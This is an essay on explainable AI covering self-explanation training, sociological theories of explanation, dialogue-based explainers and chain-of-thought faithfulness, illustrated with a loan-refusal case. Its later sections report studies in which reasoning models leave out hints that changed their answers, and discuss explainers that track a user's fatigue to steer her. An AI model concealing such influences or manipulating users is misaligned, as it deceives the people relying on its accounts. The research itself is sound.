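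In the most persuasive experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about an invented science, with terms such as "sorvian crystal" and arbitrary correct answers. The training included explanations only for ordinary questions. Yet for 90.5% of the invented questions, the model correctly predicted how its answer would change without a hint. A model that had learned to explain ordinary questions but had not been trained on the invented questions did no better than chance. Nobody could have guessed these answers from common sense, so the explanations must have drawn on what the model had learned to do.

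Measurements inside the network support this. The researchers patched activity at many points in the network and recorded how far each patch shifted the answer and how far it shifted the explanation. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89 after training with the penalty, compared with 0.53 after training without it and 0.20 in the original model. The model apparently learned to reuse the computation that produces its answers when it describes them.

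That is real but limited progress towards faithful self-explanation. The model can report that a hint changed its answer and what it would have said otherwise, but it can't yet describe the steps by which the hint had that effect. Such a report might be enough for the refused applicant, because it would tell her whether a lower debt would have got her the loan. A developer trying to repair the model would also need to know the steps.

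### Where the right answers come from

All of these methods rely on someone outside the model to establish the truth about it first. Plunkett and colleagues knew the intended weights because they had chosen them, and Binder and colleagues ran each model to see what it did. Li and colleagues used interpretability tools, and Guo and colleagues removed the hints and reran the model. Training machines to explain themselves therefore depends on people explaining them first, at least for a sample of cases.

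Any mistakes in that sample go into the training. Li and colleagues looked at 100 feature descriptions that received the lowest possible score, and blamed the reference description rather than the explainer for more than 40% of the low scores. According to one reference description, a feature responded to technical terms in computing, but it actually responded to phrases like "rather than". The trained explainer described that feature correctly, so a model can apparently overcome scattered errors in its training data.

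Systematic errors would be harder to overcome. If a bank trained its model on attributions from a version of SHAP that credits inputs the model ignores, the model would probably learn to credit them too, and to state this confidently in its explanations. A model could also learn to describe one sparse autoencoder's features perfectly, even though a second autoencoder would have found rather different ones.

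Self-explanation saves a lot of labour once there are some explanations to train on. Llama reached 71% of its final score for describing its own features after training on 0.8% of the available features. Qwen, trained on the same sample, reached 35% of its own final score, which was lower than Llama's. If 0.8% were also enough for the 34 million features of Claude 3 Sonnet, the 280 years of reading would shrink to a little over two.

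The larger hope is that a model trained on questions people can check will also answer truthfully where they can't, but the evidence for this is thin. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, but this brought no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues found improvement on new choices but tested only choices. Guo and colleagues trained each model on a single type of cue, and warn that the method fails when behaviour hardly varies. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request whatever the user's job, it can score well by always saying that the job makes no difference.

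Other methods from 2026 extend the same idea. Guo and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts, who train models to use their chain of thought to mention influences such as hints without being asked. Shenoy and colleagues train add-on components, called introspection adapters, that get models to report behaviours they learned in training. Activation oracles, from Karvonen and colleagues, are models that answer questions about a network's internal activity.

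Natural language autoencoders, from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, come closest to removing the need for prepared answers, since no person has to write correct descriptions first. Like sparse autoencoders, they learn by rebuilding a network's activity, but from English text instead of a list of features. Another network can sometimes rebuild the activity from a text even if the text doesn't describe it accurately, so this method also needs outside checks.

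Li and colleagues also suggest that developers could adjust a model's behaviour to fit an explanation they approve of, rather than adjusting the explanation to fit the behaviour. If a bank's model used applicants' postcodes but its explanations said otherwise, the bank could train the model until the explanations were true. This would partly restore what MYCIN had, a stated rule that the machine actually follows, although the bank would have to keep testing whether the model followed it.

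People may still trust fluent self-explanations too much. Li and colleagues warn that more faithful explanations might encourage this, and that a model that understands itself better could also be better at deceiving people. They want self-explanations to complement outside methods, and say that people must always check them by more rigorous means when the stakes are high.

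## The case for explanation without transparency

Researchers who train models to explain themselves want the explanation to match the computation behind the answer. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, Esposito (2023) thinks most users don't need such a match. She argues that people explain themselves all the time without revealing what goes on in their heads, so an opaque machine could do the same.

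### Communication without shared thoughts

She starts from a theory of communication by the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought that people cannot transfer thoughts to one another. His theory differs from the better-known one by Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver, in which a message travels from a sender to a receiver along a noisy channel, and communication succeeds if it arrives intact. In Luhmann's theory, when a loan officer tells a customer that her debt is too high, the customer forms her own thought from his words and from what she takes him to be trying to tell her. Her thought may be about school fees, which he knows nothing about. They can still have a sensible conversation, because a shared language and shared conventions keep their separate thoughts roughly coordinated.

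If communication never gives people access to each other's thoughts, explanation can't either. For Esposito, an explanation is a new statement that someone makes because the first one left the listener puzzled. Luhmann called explanations "reformulations with the added benefit of better connectivity", meaning roughly that they give the listener more to use in her reply. The right reformulation depends on the situation, as in Tilly's account of reason-giving. An explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough "to respond, object, elaborate".

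People also tend to put together reasons for their actions only afterward, if somebody asks, by a process separate from the one that led to the action. Esposito sees no reason to demand more of machines. A second program can produce the explanation after the network has finished, usually from different information than the network used.

Since the network already has its result by then, explaining it can't make the result any less accurate. This is her answer to the common worry that developers must choose between clever systems and explainable ones. AI systems don't have to become more stupid, she writes, but "must learn to communicate". (The saving is worth less to a bank with a small table of figures, where a readable model may be just as accurate anyway.)

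### Two explanations of one refusal

Esposito expects different users to get different explanations of the same output. Suppose the refused applicant and the bank's auditor both ask about the score of 0.42. The program could tell the applicant that she would have scored 0.55 with her present income and an average debt, and that the bank lends at 0.50 or above. She might reply that the bank's figure for her debt is out of date, or ask how much she would have to pay off to qualify.

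The auditor could get the Shapley contributions of income and debt, along with the extra 0.03 the applicant loses for having both low income and high debt. The auditor might then ask whether this extra penalty is fair to people who borrow because they earn little. Neither the auditor nor the applicant has seen the model's weights, and each would have learned little from the explanation given to the other.

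Both of these answers come from running the network, but Esposito's test of success doesn't require that. The network's only inputs are income and debt, but suppose the letter gave the applicant's short time in her current job as the reason for the decision. She could still respond that she left her last job for better pay, object that two years is long enough, or ask how much longer she needs to stay, and the conversation would continue without difficulty.

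### Asking more of machines than of people

Esposito could reply that people's explanations are often no better. She thinks the field applies a double standard, because it wants algorithms to reveal how they reached a conclusion while it accepts rationalisations from people. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues this at length. It cites research suggesting that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors. Judges also have wide discretion, and appeal courts rarely overturn their view of a witness's credibility. A judge may list the factors behind a sentence and the weight she gave each, but nobody can inspect how she arrived at those weights.

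Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people can explain behaviour in terms of physics, of design, or of beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, her reasons are enough for almost any purpose, and a record of her neurons would be much less useful. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of automated decisions to work at a similar level to Mary's reasons. In one of their examples, a driver learns that he would have got the cheapest insurance if he had done no more than 10% of his driving at night.

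They support a legal right to an explanation and want standards to rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. But they object to proposals like that of a House of Lords committee, which wanted some uses of neural networks to wait until the networks could give a full explanation. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a similar argument from researchers who think that demanding more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people could harm society. The magazine points out that this argument depends on the algorithms being more accurate, which somebody has to show for each use.

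Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are as opaque as machines but thinks their opacity is less dangerous. Human minds evolved slowly and work in much the same way from one person to the next, so we have a fair idea of how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and serve different goals. Hill is partly worried about a hypothetical AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would do. He also has the more ordinary worry that an AI system may discriminate in new ways, unlike the predictable ways in which people are racist, and still give reasons that sound perfectly human.

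He doesn't show how often this happens, but the pneumonia model is a good example of a mistake that is strange by human standards. Doctors have plenty of biases, yet it is hard to imagine one who treats asthma as protection against dying of pneumonia. If the hospital had received the sort of reason a doctor might give, it would have been less likely to notice the mistake.

Unlike a network, a person can also be punished for giving false reasons. A bank can dismiss a loan officer who lies about his, for example. Zerilli and colleagues rejected this objection because, they argued, people need the threat of punishment only to counteract motives that machines don't have. Their answer works better for corrupt decisions than for false explanations. A loan officer who may have to defend his reasons under questioning has an incentive to check them first. A program that writes explanations has no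 such incentive unless its developers train it to be accurate.

A simpler argument for holding machines to a higher standard than people is that machines can meet it. A bank can rerun its network on altered applications, but it can't rerun a loan officer's judgment, and the officer has some right to keep his thoughts private. We accept thin explanations from people partly because we can't get better ones.

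We also accept some very bad explanations. In a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let someone push in who gave a reason, even if the reason was "because I have to make copies". Zerilli and colleagues use the result to show that having to justify a decision to a group doesn't guarantee good justifications. It is also a reason not to judge machines by what people accept from each other.

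### Accepting inexplicability

Esposito still wants opaque machines to give some account of themselves. Weinberger (2023), in *A Plea for Inexplicability*, doubts that there is always an account to give. He thinks Western culture treats the world as something to master, and that explanations provide both a means of mastering it and an excuse for doing so. On that view, a machine nobody can explain looks like a failure. When people say "We don't know how it works", Weinberger is more struck that it works. He argues that some models are inexplicable because the world is too. They succeed by finding real patterns made up of so many tiny connections that nobody could put them into words.

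Weinberger argues that everyday life is full of things nobody can fully explain. Scientists can predict to within minutes when a probe will fly past Pluto, but nobody can fully explain why a restaurant ran out of eggplant parmigiana. He sees explanations as tools that only have to be accurate enough for the job. He doesn't oppose research on interpretability, and he notes that people can test for some kinds of bias without knowing where the bias comes from. He also calls his conclusion an "unsupported and irresponsible opinion".

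The claim that a system works still needs checking. The pneumonia model worked on past records but would have been dangerous to use. The plea also applies better to events than to decisions. Whether a borrower repays may depend on many accidents that nobody can trace, but the bank's refusal followed from a score and a threshold. The bank chose the threshold and can find out what affected the score.

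That becomes harder when people no longer have names for the inputs. John-Mathews and Cardon (2023), in *The Crisis of Social Categories in the Age of AI*, begin with the designer of a hiring system who wants competent and motivated candidates. No column in the data records competence, so the designer has to use columns that seem to stand for it, such as qualifications. They call the set of ideal qualities the designer has in mind the hypothesis space. The hypothesis space lets critics ask whether qualifications measure competence and whether using them excludes a particular group.

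John-Mathews and Cardon compare two sets of data on loan applicants. The German dataset has twenty inputs, most of them familiar categories such as type of job. The other contains people's online purchases, phone calls, use of apps, movements and social media posts. Nobody can say what ideal quality a single journey or phone call is meant to measure. John-Mathews and Cardon think such data are attractive partly because people have come to resent the old categories. Patients don't want doctors to reduce them to their disease, for example, and social scientists have spent decades showing how artificial official statistics can be. But if a model compares only streams of behaviour, showing that it treats one group worse than another becomes much harder. In her introduction to the Bielefeld papers, Esposito asks whether criticism of such systems is still possible.

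Critics can still check whether a model treats groups unequally when it doesn't use categories such as sex, but they have to supply those categories themselves. An auditor who separately recorded loan applicants' sex could compare approval rates for men and women, even if the model never received that information. But the bank may not hold that data, and the comparison wouldn't show which purchases or phone calls caused any difference. John-Mathews and Cardon want social scientists to study the calculations much more closely, rather than accept that nobody can follow them.

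Data of this kind also make Esposito's approach riskier. A program could attribute a refusal to "your spending habits", which would give the applicant something to discuss, but the phrase would be the program's own summary of thousands of small records. When the inputs are less like anything people talk about, the program has to make up more to be understood.

### Control over a machine nobody can see into

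Esposito wants explanations to keep a conversation going and also to let users "explore, verify, contest what the machine has done", and so exercise some control over it. She is right that users don't need to understand the mechanism to do this. Most drivers can't explain how a brake works, but they can stop the car because pressing the pedal reliably slows it.

The applicant needs the same kind of reliability. Suppose the letter says that an average debt would get her the loan. If she pays off enough to reach the average, applies again and scores 0.55, the letter has given her some control over the outcome. If the letter instead says she was refused because of her short time in the job, she may wait two years and score 0.42 again.

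An explanation can therefore differ from the network's process and still be useful, provided it is right about what the network would do if the inputs changed. Esposito comes close to this condition by saying that users must understand what the algorithm does well enough to control its results, but she does not include it in her test of success. She could add it with little harm to her argument, because a second program can check its explanations by rerunning the network with changed inputs. Nobody has to look inside the network or make it less accurate to do this.

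She concedes at the end of her paper that a successful explanation only helps users make sense of what the machine communicates and doesn't guarantee good use of the result. She treats the consequences as a question outside explainable AI. This is hard to reconcile with the promise of control, because an applicant who fully understands a false explanation may be worse off than one who can't understand the letter and demands to see a manager.

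Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, also build on Luhmann but are more doubtful about the machine's role in communication. Luhmann divided communication into information, utterance and understanding. For the refused loan, the information might be that debt lowered the score, and the utterance might be a letter or a chart. The applicant understands when she distinguishes what the bank is telling her from how it says it. Keenan and Sokol argue that a computer can select the information and the form but can't understand anything, so it only simulates communication. If she objects, neither the model nor the program that explains it can "change its mind".

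Language models make this objection seem dated, but they don't really answer it. They readily change their answers, including correct ones. However, if one program scores the loans and another discusses them, the second can agree with everything the applicant says while her score stays at 0.42. What she says makes a difference only if the bank has a way to feed it back into the decision.

Keenan and Sokol also use Luhmann to shift attention from the individual to the organisation. In his theory, law, medicine and the economy each have their own criteria for judging information, so a lawyer may see a possible breach of the law where a banker sees a bad debt avoided. A doctor can understand an explanation and still have no use for it if it doesn't fit the way the hospital makes decisions. Doctors wanted to know the causes behind the predictions of Sepsis Watch, a hospital model, but couldn't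 get them. The model's developers concentrated instead on showing that it worked within the hospital's existing relationships.

Doctors don't normally expect the machine that analyses a blood sample to explain itself. They rely on the manufacturer, the body that certified the machine and the technician who inspects it. Keenan and Sokol would like AI to become a similarly predictable tool, which doctors could use to explore possible actions and their consequences while remaining responsible for the decision. The blood test example supports Esposito's view that people can work sensibly with opaque machines, although here the machine gives no explanation at all.

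A bank would find it harder to certify its network this way. A second laboratory can retest the same blood, but the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them anyway.

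## The case for building explanations in dialogue

By Esposito's test, an explanation works if the listener can respond to it. A few years earlier, in *Explanation as a Social Practice* (Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues, 2020), she, Matzner, Rohlfing and seventeen others argued that the listener's responses also help to make the explanation. They call this co-construction. If they are right, choosing between people and machines is a false choice, because neither side can finish an explanation alone.

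Rohlfing and colleagues argue that an accurate description of a system's insides isn't a complete explanation regardless of who is listening. They also think that personalisation, as most developers practise it, doesn't go far enough. A bank could sort its customers into beginners and experts and write a letter for each group, but a customer's understanding changes as she reads, so the label is soon out of date. She also may not know at the start what she needs to ask. If she asks why the bank refused her, she may discover halfway through the answer that she doesn't know what a score is. Rohlfing and colleagues therefore call what is being explained a "moving target". They agree with Miller that explanation is social, but think he still treats it too much as a transfer of knowledge.

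### Monitoring and scaffolding

Co-construction consists of two activities. Monitoring means watching for signs that the other person follows, such as a nod, a question or a puzzled look. In an experiment by Clark and Krych, pairs who couldn't monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. (The task was not an explanation, and Rohlfing and colleagues say that somebody still needs to check whether such results carry over.)

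Scaffolding is temporary support that takes a learner slightly beyond what the learner can do alone. The term comes from research on how adults help children with tasks. The adult does the hard parts, leaves the child the manageable ones, and withdraws the help as the child improves. Both partners in an explanation can scaffold, since an explainee who says exactly where she got lost helps the explainer.

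Rohlfing and colleagues put the process into symbols. At time t the explainee (EE) has some understanding of the matter, C_EE[t]. The explainer (ER) cannot see it and works from an estimate, M_ER(C_EE[t]). The explainer also has a goal, G_ER[t], which is what the explainee ought to understand. The explainer then tries to reduce the difference,

Δ(G_ER[t], M_ER(C_EE[t])),

by offering a piece of explanation, revising the estimate in light of the response, and choosing the next piece. The goal carries a t as well because the explainee can change it. How to calculate the difference, and which signals should move the estimate, are on their list of open questions, so this is a framework and not yet a program anyone could run.

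Suppose the bank offers the refused applicant a program that can talk to her and rerun the network, to help her understand the refusal. The conversation and its new figures are invented, like the rest of the case. The program first tells her that the bank's cutoff for lending is 0.50, that she scored 0.42, and that her debt lowered the score more than her income did.

"But I've never missed a payment," she says. That suggests she takes "debt" to mean arrears, so the program lowers its estimate of what she has understood and tries a simpler explanation. It tells her that the network uses only how much she owes and how much she earns, not her payment history. With the same income and an average debt, she would have scored 0.55.

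"I can't get down to average," she says, "but I could sell the car and clear the 6,000 I owe on it." She is now asking what to do, so the program's goal has to change. It reruns the network with 6,000 less debt, gets 0.51, and tells her that this would have been enough. She checks, "So I sell the car, apply again and get the loan?" The program replies that she will if her income, her other debts and the bank's threshold stay the same.

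A letter written in advance could hardly have included the 0.51, because nobody at the bank knew she was willing to sell the car.

Rohlfing and colleagues also divide the conversation as a whole into five "jobs", a list they take from the linguist Miriam Morek. The partners establish that the topic matters, settle what needs explaining, set out the causes, steps or concepts, close the explanation, and move on to other talk. The applicant reopened the second job when she mentioned the car. Social roles outside the conversation also affect who may ask what, which matters in a bank, where one side has the money. Rohlfing and colleagues admit that their symbols leave this level out.

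A machine might have one advantage in monitoring, because people may feel less pressure to show a machine that they have understood than to show a person. Rohlfing and colleagues cite work by Howley and colleagues in which students asked more questions when learning with a robot than with a human teacher.

### Knowing why and knowing what to do

The applicant first wanted to know why the bank refused her, and then how to get the loan. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) calls the first kind of understanding comprehension, or "knowing that", and the second enabledness, or "knowing how". Either can be shallow or deep. In one of the paper's examples, a short program prints a song about 99 bottles. A student with shallow enabledness can make the song start at 77. With deep enabledness, she can also rearrange the program so that it stops printing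 "1 bottles".

For the refused loan, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Her debt lowered the score. | Low income and high debt together cost her 0.03 more than the two did separately. |
| Enabledness | Selling the car would have got her the loan. | She can work out which mixtures of higher income and lower debt would be enough. |

Buschmeier and colleagues expect comprehension and enabledness to depend on each other, especially for complicated actions. They don't think everyone needs deep comprehension or deep enabledness. For example, a customer who only wants to know whether to sell her car could be annoyed by a long explanation of how the inputs interact.

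Enabledness is a stricter test than Esposito's, because a false reason can't teach the applicant how to get the loan.

### Three features of social explainable AI

The research programme built on these ideas is called social explainable AI (sXAI). Its handbook came out of a meeting in Shonan, Japan, in September 2023. The editors' definition of sXAI, given in TRR 318's *Toward a More Social Approach to AI Research*, covers systems that adapt interactively to users so that system and user can develop satisfactory explanations together. In the handbook, *Social Explainable AI*, Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues (2026) identify three characteristics of social interaction that such systems should have: patternedness, incrementality and multimodality. The report on the Shonan meeting describes each one (Främling, Lim and Rohlfing (2023), in *Social Explainable AI*).

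Patternedness means that interactions follow a familiar course, with familiar roles. When a parent and a small child read a picture book, the parent gets the child's attention, points, asks what the thing is and supplies the word. Because the routine stays the same, the child can concentrate on the new word. Similarly, a bank's program could always give the threshold first, then the score, then what would change it.

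Incrementality means explaining in pieces, with each piece building on what both partners have contributed so far. For example, the applicant's remark about missed payments changed the next sentence she heard.

Multimodality means that people communicate with gestures, gaze, tone of voice and pictures as well as words. At the meeting, Grimminger and Buschmeier showed a video of someone explaining a board game. The listener's non-verbal signals revealed both understanding and misunderstanding. A text chat loses nearly all of these signals. The bank's program could use only the applicant's words, her pauses and perhaps the way she types.

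### What recorded conversations look like

In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) studied how people explain things in conversation. They collected 398 explanatory conversations from sources including journalists' interviews, chatbot transcripts, Reddit question sessions and US Supreme Court hearings. They labelled each passage by hand, for example as a "why" question, an explanation or a counterargument, and turned the common sequences into a protocol, a set of rules for which move may follow which.

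A conversation under this protocol can start with a question, an explanation or an argument. After a question, the explainer either explains or asks for clarification. After an explanation, the explainee can acknowledge it, ask for more or dispute it. A dispute starts an argument, and the explanation can resume when the argument ends. Arguments were common in most of the conversations between people, but people hardly ever argued with chatbots. Most types of conversation tended to end with an explanation, so the explainer often had no final sign that the explainee had understood.

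Madumal and colleagues then tried the protocol on 14 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railway routes. A program tracked the opponent's eye movements and predicted where he would build next. It appeared to explain its predictions in a chat window, but a hidden human typed the messages, following the protocol. In one exchange, the player disagreed with a prediction and said the opponent was heading for El Paso. The hidden human conceded the point, because the opponent was by then looking at El Paso.

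Of 101 conversations, 96 fitted the protocol. In the other five, people made moves that the rules didn't allow, such as starting an argument before the previous exchange had finished. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, since the hidden typist followed the rules and had instructions to end any conversation in which the player broke them. The researchers didn't measure whether the explanations helped anyone understand or win. They showed that people can talk within these rules, which is useful to someone designing a chat program but is little evidence of whether the program would explain well.

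The research centre, TRR 318, studied everyday explanations between people in more detail. Rohlfing and the centre's other spokesperson, the computer scientist Philipp Cimiano, summed up its first four years in *Artificial intelligence*, a Paderborn University interview. Explanations often begin as a monologue, but the listener usually becomes active, asking questions or looking confused. After telling people what to do, it can help to tell them what to avoid. The researchers also asked participants to look back over a conversation and pick out their "aha moments", so that they could study when understanding changed as well as whether it did. The interview contains no figures, and none of these findings is very surprising, but they are mainly useful for deciding what programmers should imitate.

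### SNAPE and the board game

The centre's best-tested attempt at imitation is the program Robrecht and Kopp describe in *SNAPE*. It keeps a partner model, a running estimate of what the explainee understands and what she is like. After each response, it updates the estimate and decides what to explain next and how.

*A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations* (2023) compared an adaptive explainer with an interactive one that didn't adapt and one that allowed no interaction. It concluded that whether to adapt depends on the goal of the explanation, the complexity of the subject and outside constraints. It also warned that adaptive conversations differ so much from each other that results vary widely.

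A newer version, SNAPE-PM, explains the board game Quarto!, in which your opponent chooses the piece you must place. The program stores the game as a network of facts and estimates how well the explainee has understood each one. It also estimates four other things about her:

- expertise, partly from how much positive feedback she gives
- cognitive load (how hard her working memory is having to work), partly from whether she types more slowly or deletes more than usual
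- attentiveness, from how often she responds
- cooperativeness, from how often she asks questions of her own

The program chooses what to explain next mostly based on which facts she has understood, and it uses the other four estimates to decide how to explain it. It might tell a beginner just that the opponent picks her piece, and tell an experienced player how this differs from chess.

*Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) reports an online trial with 199 people, divided about equally into three groups. The first group read each fact once and couldn't respond. The second could click on a smiling or frowning face and type questions, but the program updated only its estimates of what they knew. The third used the full system. Everyone then rated the explanation and took a 32-item test on the game. The table compares the two adaptive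 versions with the one-way explanation.

| Outcome | Adapts to knowledge only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding of the game | No significant gain | Higher |
| Deep understanding of the game | No significant gain | Higher |
| Feeling of control | Higher | Higher |
| Impression that the explanation adapted | Higher | Higher |
| Impression of consistency | Lower | Lower |
| Impression of structure and relevance | No difference reported | Lower |
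| Satisfaction | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Feeling of having understood | No significant difference | No significant difference |

People who used the full system understood the game better but didn't feel that they did. Some of the lower ratings may be due to SNAPE-PM sometimes putting off answering a question because it estimated that the person hadn't yet grasped the facts needed to follow the answer. A human teacher would probably have said so, but the program just explained something else. The developers want it to comment on such choices.

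The trial doesn't establish the developers' conclusion that the fuller partner model made the difference, because the scores of the two adaptive groups did not differ significantly. Judging by the published test statistics, the full system raised general understanding by a little under half a standard deviation compared with the one-way explanation, and adapting to knowledge alone raised it by about a third. With about 66 people in each group, the difference between those gains could easily be chance. Explanations averaged 146 turns with the full system and 147 without it, although the developers also credit the fuller model with shortening them.

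The one-way explanation took only 80 turns. It never repeated a fact, gave an example or answered a question, so the full system may have done better partly because people spent longer on the material. A fairer comparison would include a third group that received the same extra examples in a fixed order. The trial is decent evidence that a conversation teaches a board game better than a one-way explanation, and weaker evidence that estimating someone's attentiveness or cognitive load helps.

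### A well-adapted explanation can still be false

SNAPE-PM's developers could write the rules of Quarto! into its network of facts because the rules are public, but nobody can do that for the reasons behind an opaque model's output. In the framework's notation, an explanation succeeds when the estimate of the explainee's understanding matches the explainer's goal, and neither the estimate nor the goal refers to what the bank's network did. If the program wrongly records the applicant's short time in her job as the reason the bank refused her, it can monitor her understanding and scaffold the explanation flawlessly and still convince her of that false reason.

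Buschmeier and colleagues accept that understanding isn't always factual, and mention the belief that the earth is the centre of the universe as something people once shared as "knowledge". This is reasonable in a description of how people understand things, but a customer deciding whether to sell her car needs a true answer.

SNAPE-PM's developers reply that explaining a system's behaviour and tailoring an explanation to its audience are complementary tasks. The invented loan conversation supports this view, because each of the program's claims about the score came from running the network. At Shonan, Främling recommended supplying such content with his own method, which can be used to answer "why?", "why not?" and "what if?" questions about a model.

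Still, dialogue makes explanations harder to check. An auditor can test the claims in a standard letter once for each applicant, but a conversation produces new claims with every question. The program would have to test each claim before making it, or the auditor would have to sample the transcripts. Adapting to the listener also creates pressure to simplify whenever someone seems confused, and each simplification may leave out something important.

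An explanation can also deceive without anyone having bad intentions. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces deceptive explanations to technical limits, people's biases and organisations' priorities, as well as to malice. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, worry particularly about research that models explanations on human ones, and demonstrate the problem in a user study.

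### Adapting to people in order to steer them

A program that can detect when a customer is tired or confused could use this to help her or to get rid of her. Suppose the bank's program detects that the applicant is typing slowly and deleting a lot. It could switch to shorter sentences, or it could choose that moment to tell her that most people find it easier to apply again next year. Both responses depend on the same partner model, and the framework's formula doesn't distinguish between them because the explainer sets the goal, which could be "she knows how to qualify" or "she stops complaining".

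The handbook's last chapter, *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI* (Alpsancar and Klenk, 2026), addresses this objection. It argues that explainable AI can reduce the risk of AI manipulating and deceiving people but brings risks of its own, some of them specific to its social character. The chapter treats both adaptivity and social interaction as possible means of manipulation, and it reviews several philosophical theories of manipulation, including that it is covert and that it bypasses a person's reason. The tired applicant's case would count as manipulation under either theory. She doesn't know that the program is tracking her typing, and the suggestion works because she is tired, not because waiting is a good idea.

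Alpsancar and Klenk still see promise in the social character of sXAI for skilful users, including those with a "healthy distrust". An applicant who can ask "is that true of me, or of most people?" has a defence that the reader of a letter lacks. But the people who most need a patient explanation may be the least likely to ask such questions. Rohlfing and colleagues want explanations to empower people, but warn against making empowerment another burden on them.

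A bank could reduce the risk by telling customers what the program estimates about them and letting them switch it off. The SNAPE-PM trial shows little benefit from the extra estimates, so the bank could also keep only the estimate of what the customer has understood. That would remove much of what could be used to manipulate the customer, possibly without making the explanation much worse.

### Chatbots that already converse

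When the centre began, most AI explanations were still "one-shot, non-personalized and one-way", in the words of *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024). ChatGPT appeared partway through the first funding phase, and Cimiano names it as a major challenge. Anyone can now ask a language model to explain Quarto!, say "I'm lost" and get a simpler version, without anyone having to build a network of facts.

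Cimiano replies that such models often ignore the situation and don't really understand who is asking or why. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) partly supports him. The researchers instructed language models to monitor and scaffold, then had people learn a topic from them. The models asked questions to check understanding, adjusted the readability of their explanations and encouraged people to take part. But the researchers concluded that real co-construction would need models that do this consistently and adapt as understanding changes. Language models have been improving quickly, so this early 2025 result may not describe current ones.

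SNAPE-PM's developers have a more lasting argument for their design. Anyone can inspect the program to see why it chose an example over a comparison, whereas using a language model to explain an opaque system adds a second opaque system. But SNAPE-PM already uses a small language model to interpret typed questions. The developers plan to compare SNAPE-PM with a system that runs entirely on a language model, but until they do, nobody knows whether it explains Quarto! any better than a chatbot.

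The centre has also moved towards language models. The German Research Foundation is funding a second phase from January 2026, and TRR 318 now has more than 60 researchers from seven disciplines working on 20 subprojects. One new project studies how people prompt systems like ChatGPT for explanations. Another aims to adapt language models to recognise what a person has understood and where she is still unsure.

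The second phase concentrates on context, meaning the setting, the people involved and the knowledge they build up as they talk. This directly addresses Cimiano's complaint about language models. For the refused applicant, the program might keep the information about the car for when she applies again, or detect that she is reading on her phone at work. But this information would also make it easier for the program to discourage her if the bank wanted her to give up.

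## Whether machines' accounts of themselves are accurate

Models trained to explain themselves can do so fairly well within the range of their training. The evidence about other models is more mixed, and it is easy to misread because it covers three different kinds of account.

Suppose the bank used a language model to decide on loans, and somebody had added a line to the applicant's file saying that the branch manager expected a refusal. The model's chain of thought, which it writes before the decision, might not mention that line. If the applicant later asked why the bank had refused her, the model would write a new explanation, which could omit the line even if the chain of thought had included it. If she asked what the model had been thinking about as it read her file, its reply would be a claim about activity inside the network, and someone would have to look there to check it.

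### The hint experiment

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of reasoning text in 2023. They added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a version with four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
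2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to C. A model that ignores the hint has no reason to mention it.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. The method is the counterfactual test with a hint in place of the inserted word.

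Chen and colleagues applied it in 2025 to two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out just to be brief.

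Young tested 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download on 498 exam questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Two systems scored their reasoning. One searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor suggested", and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The other was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

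| What the hint claims | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel | Acknowledged, by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question mark it as correct | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

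(Young also tried moving the hinted answer to the top of the list. It changed few answers, and there was no hint text for the reasoning to mention.)

By Sonnet's scoring, the models disclosed social pressure least often and rule-breaking most often. The manager's line in the loan file resembles a professor's opinion more than a stolen answer key, so it may be an influence that models often fail to disclose. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is a problem for tests that use only misleading hints, because most information people give a model is meant to help.

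Sonnet's scores varied widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his scoring was more generous, and that DeepSeek may have updated the model. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the model has become more open.

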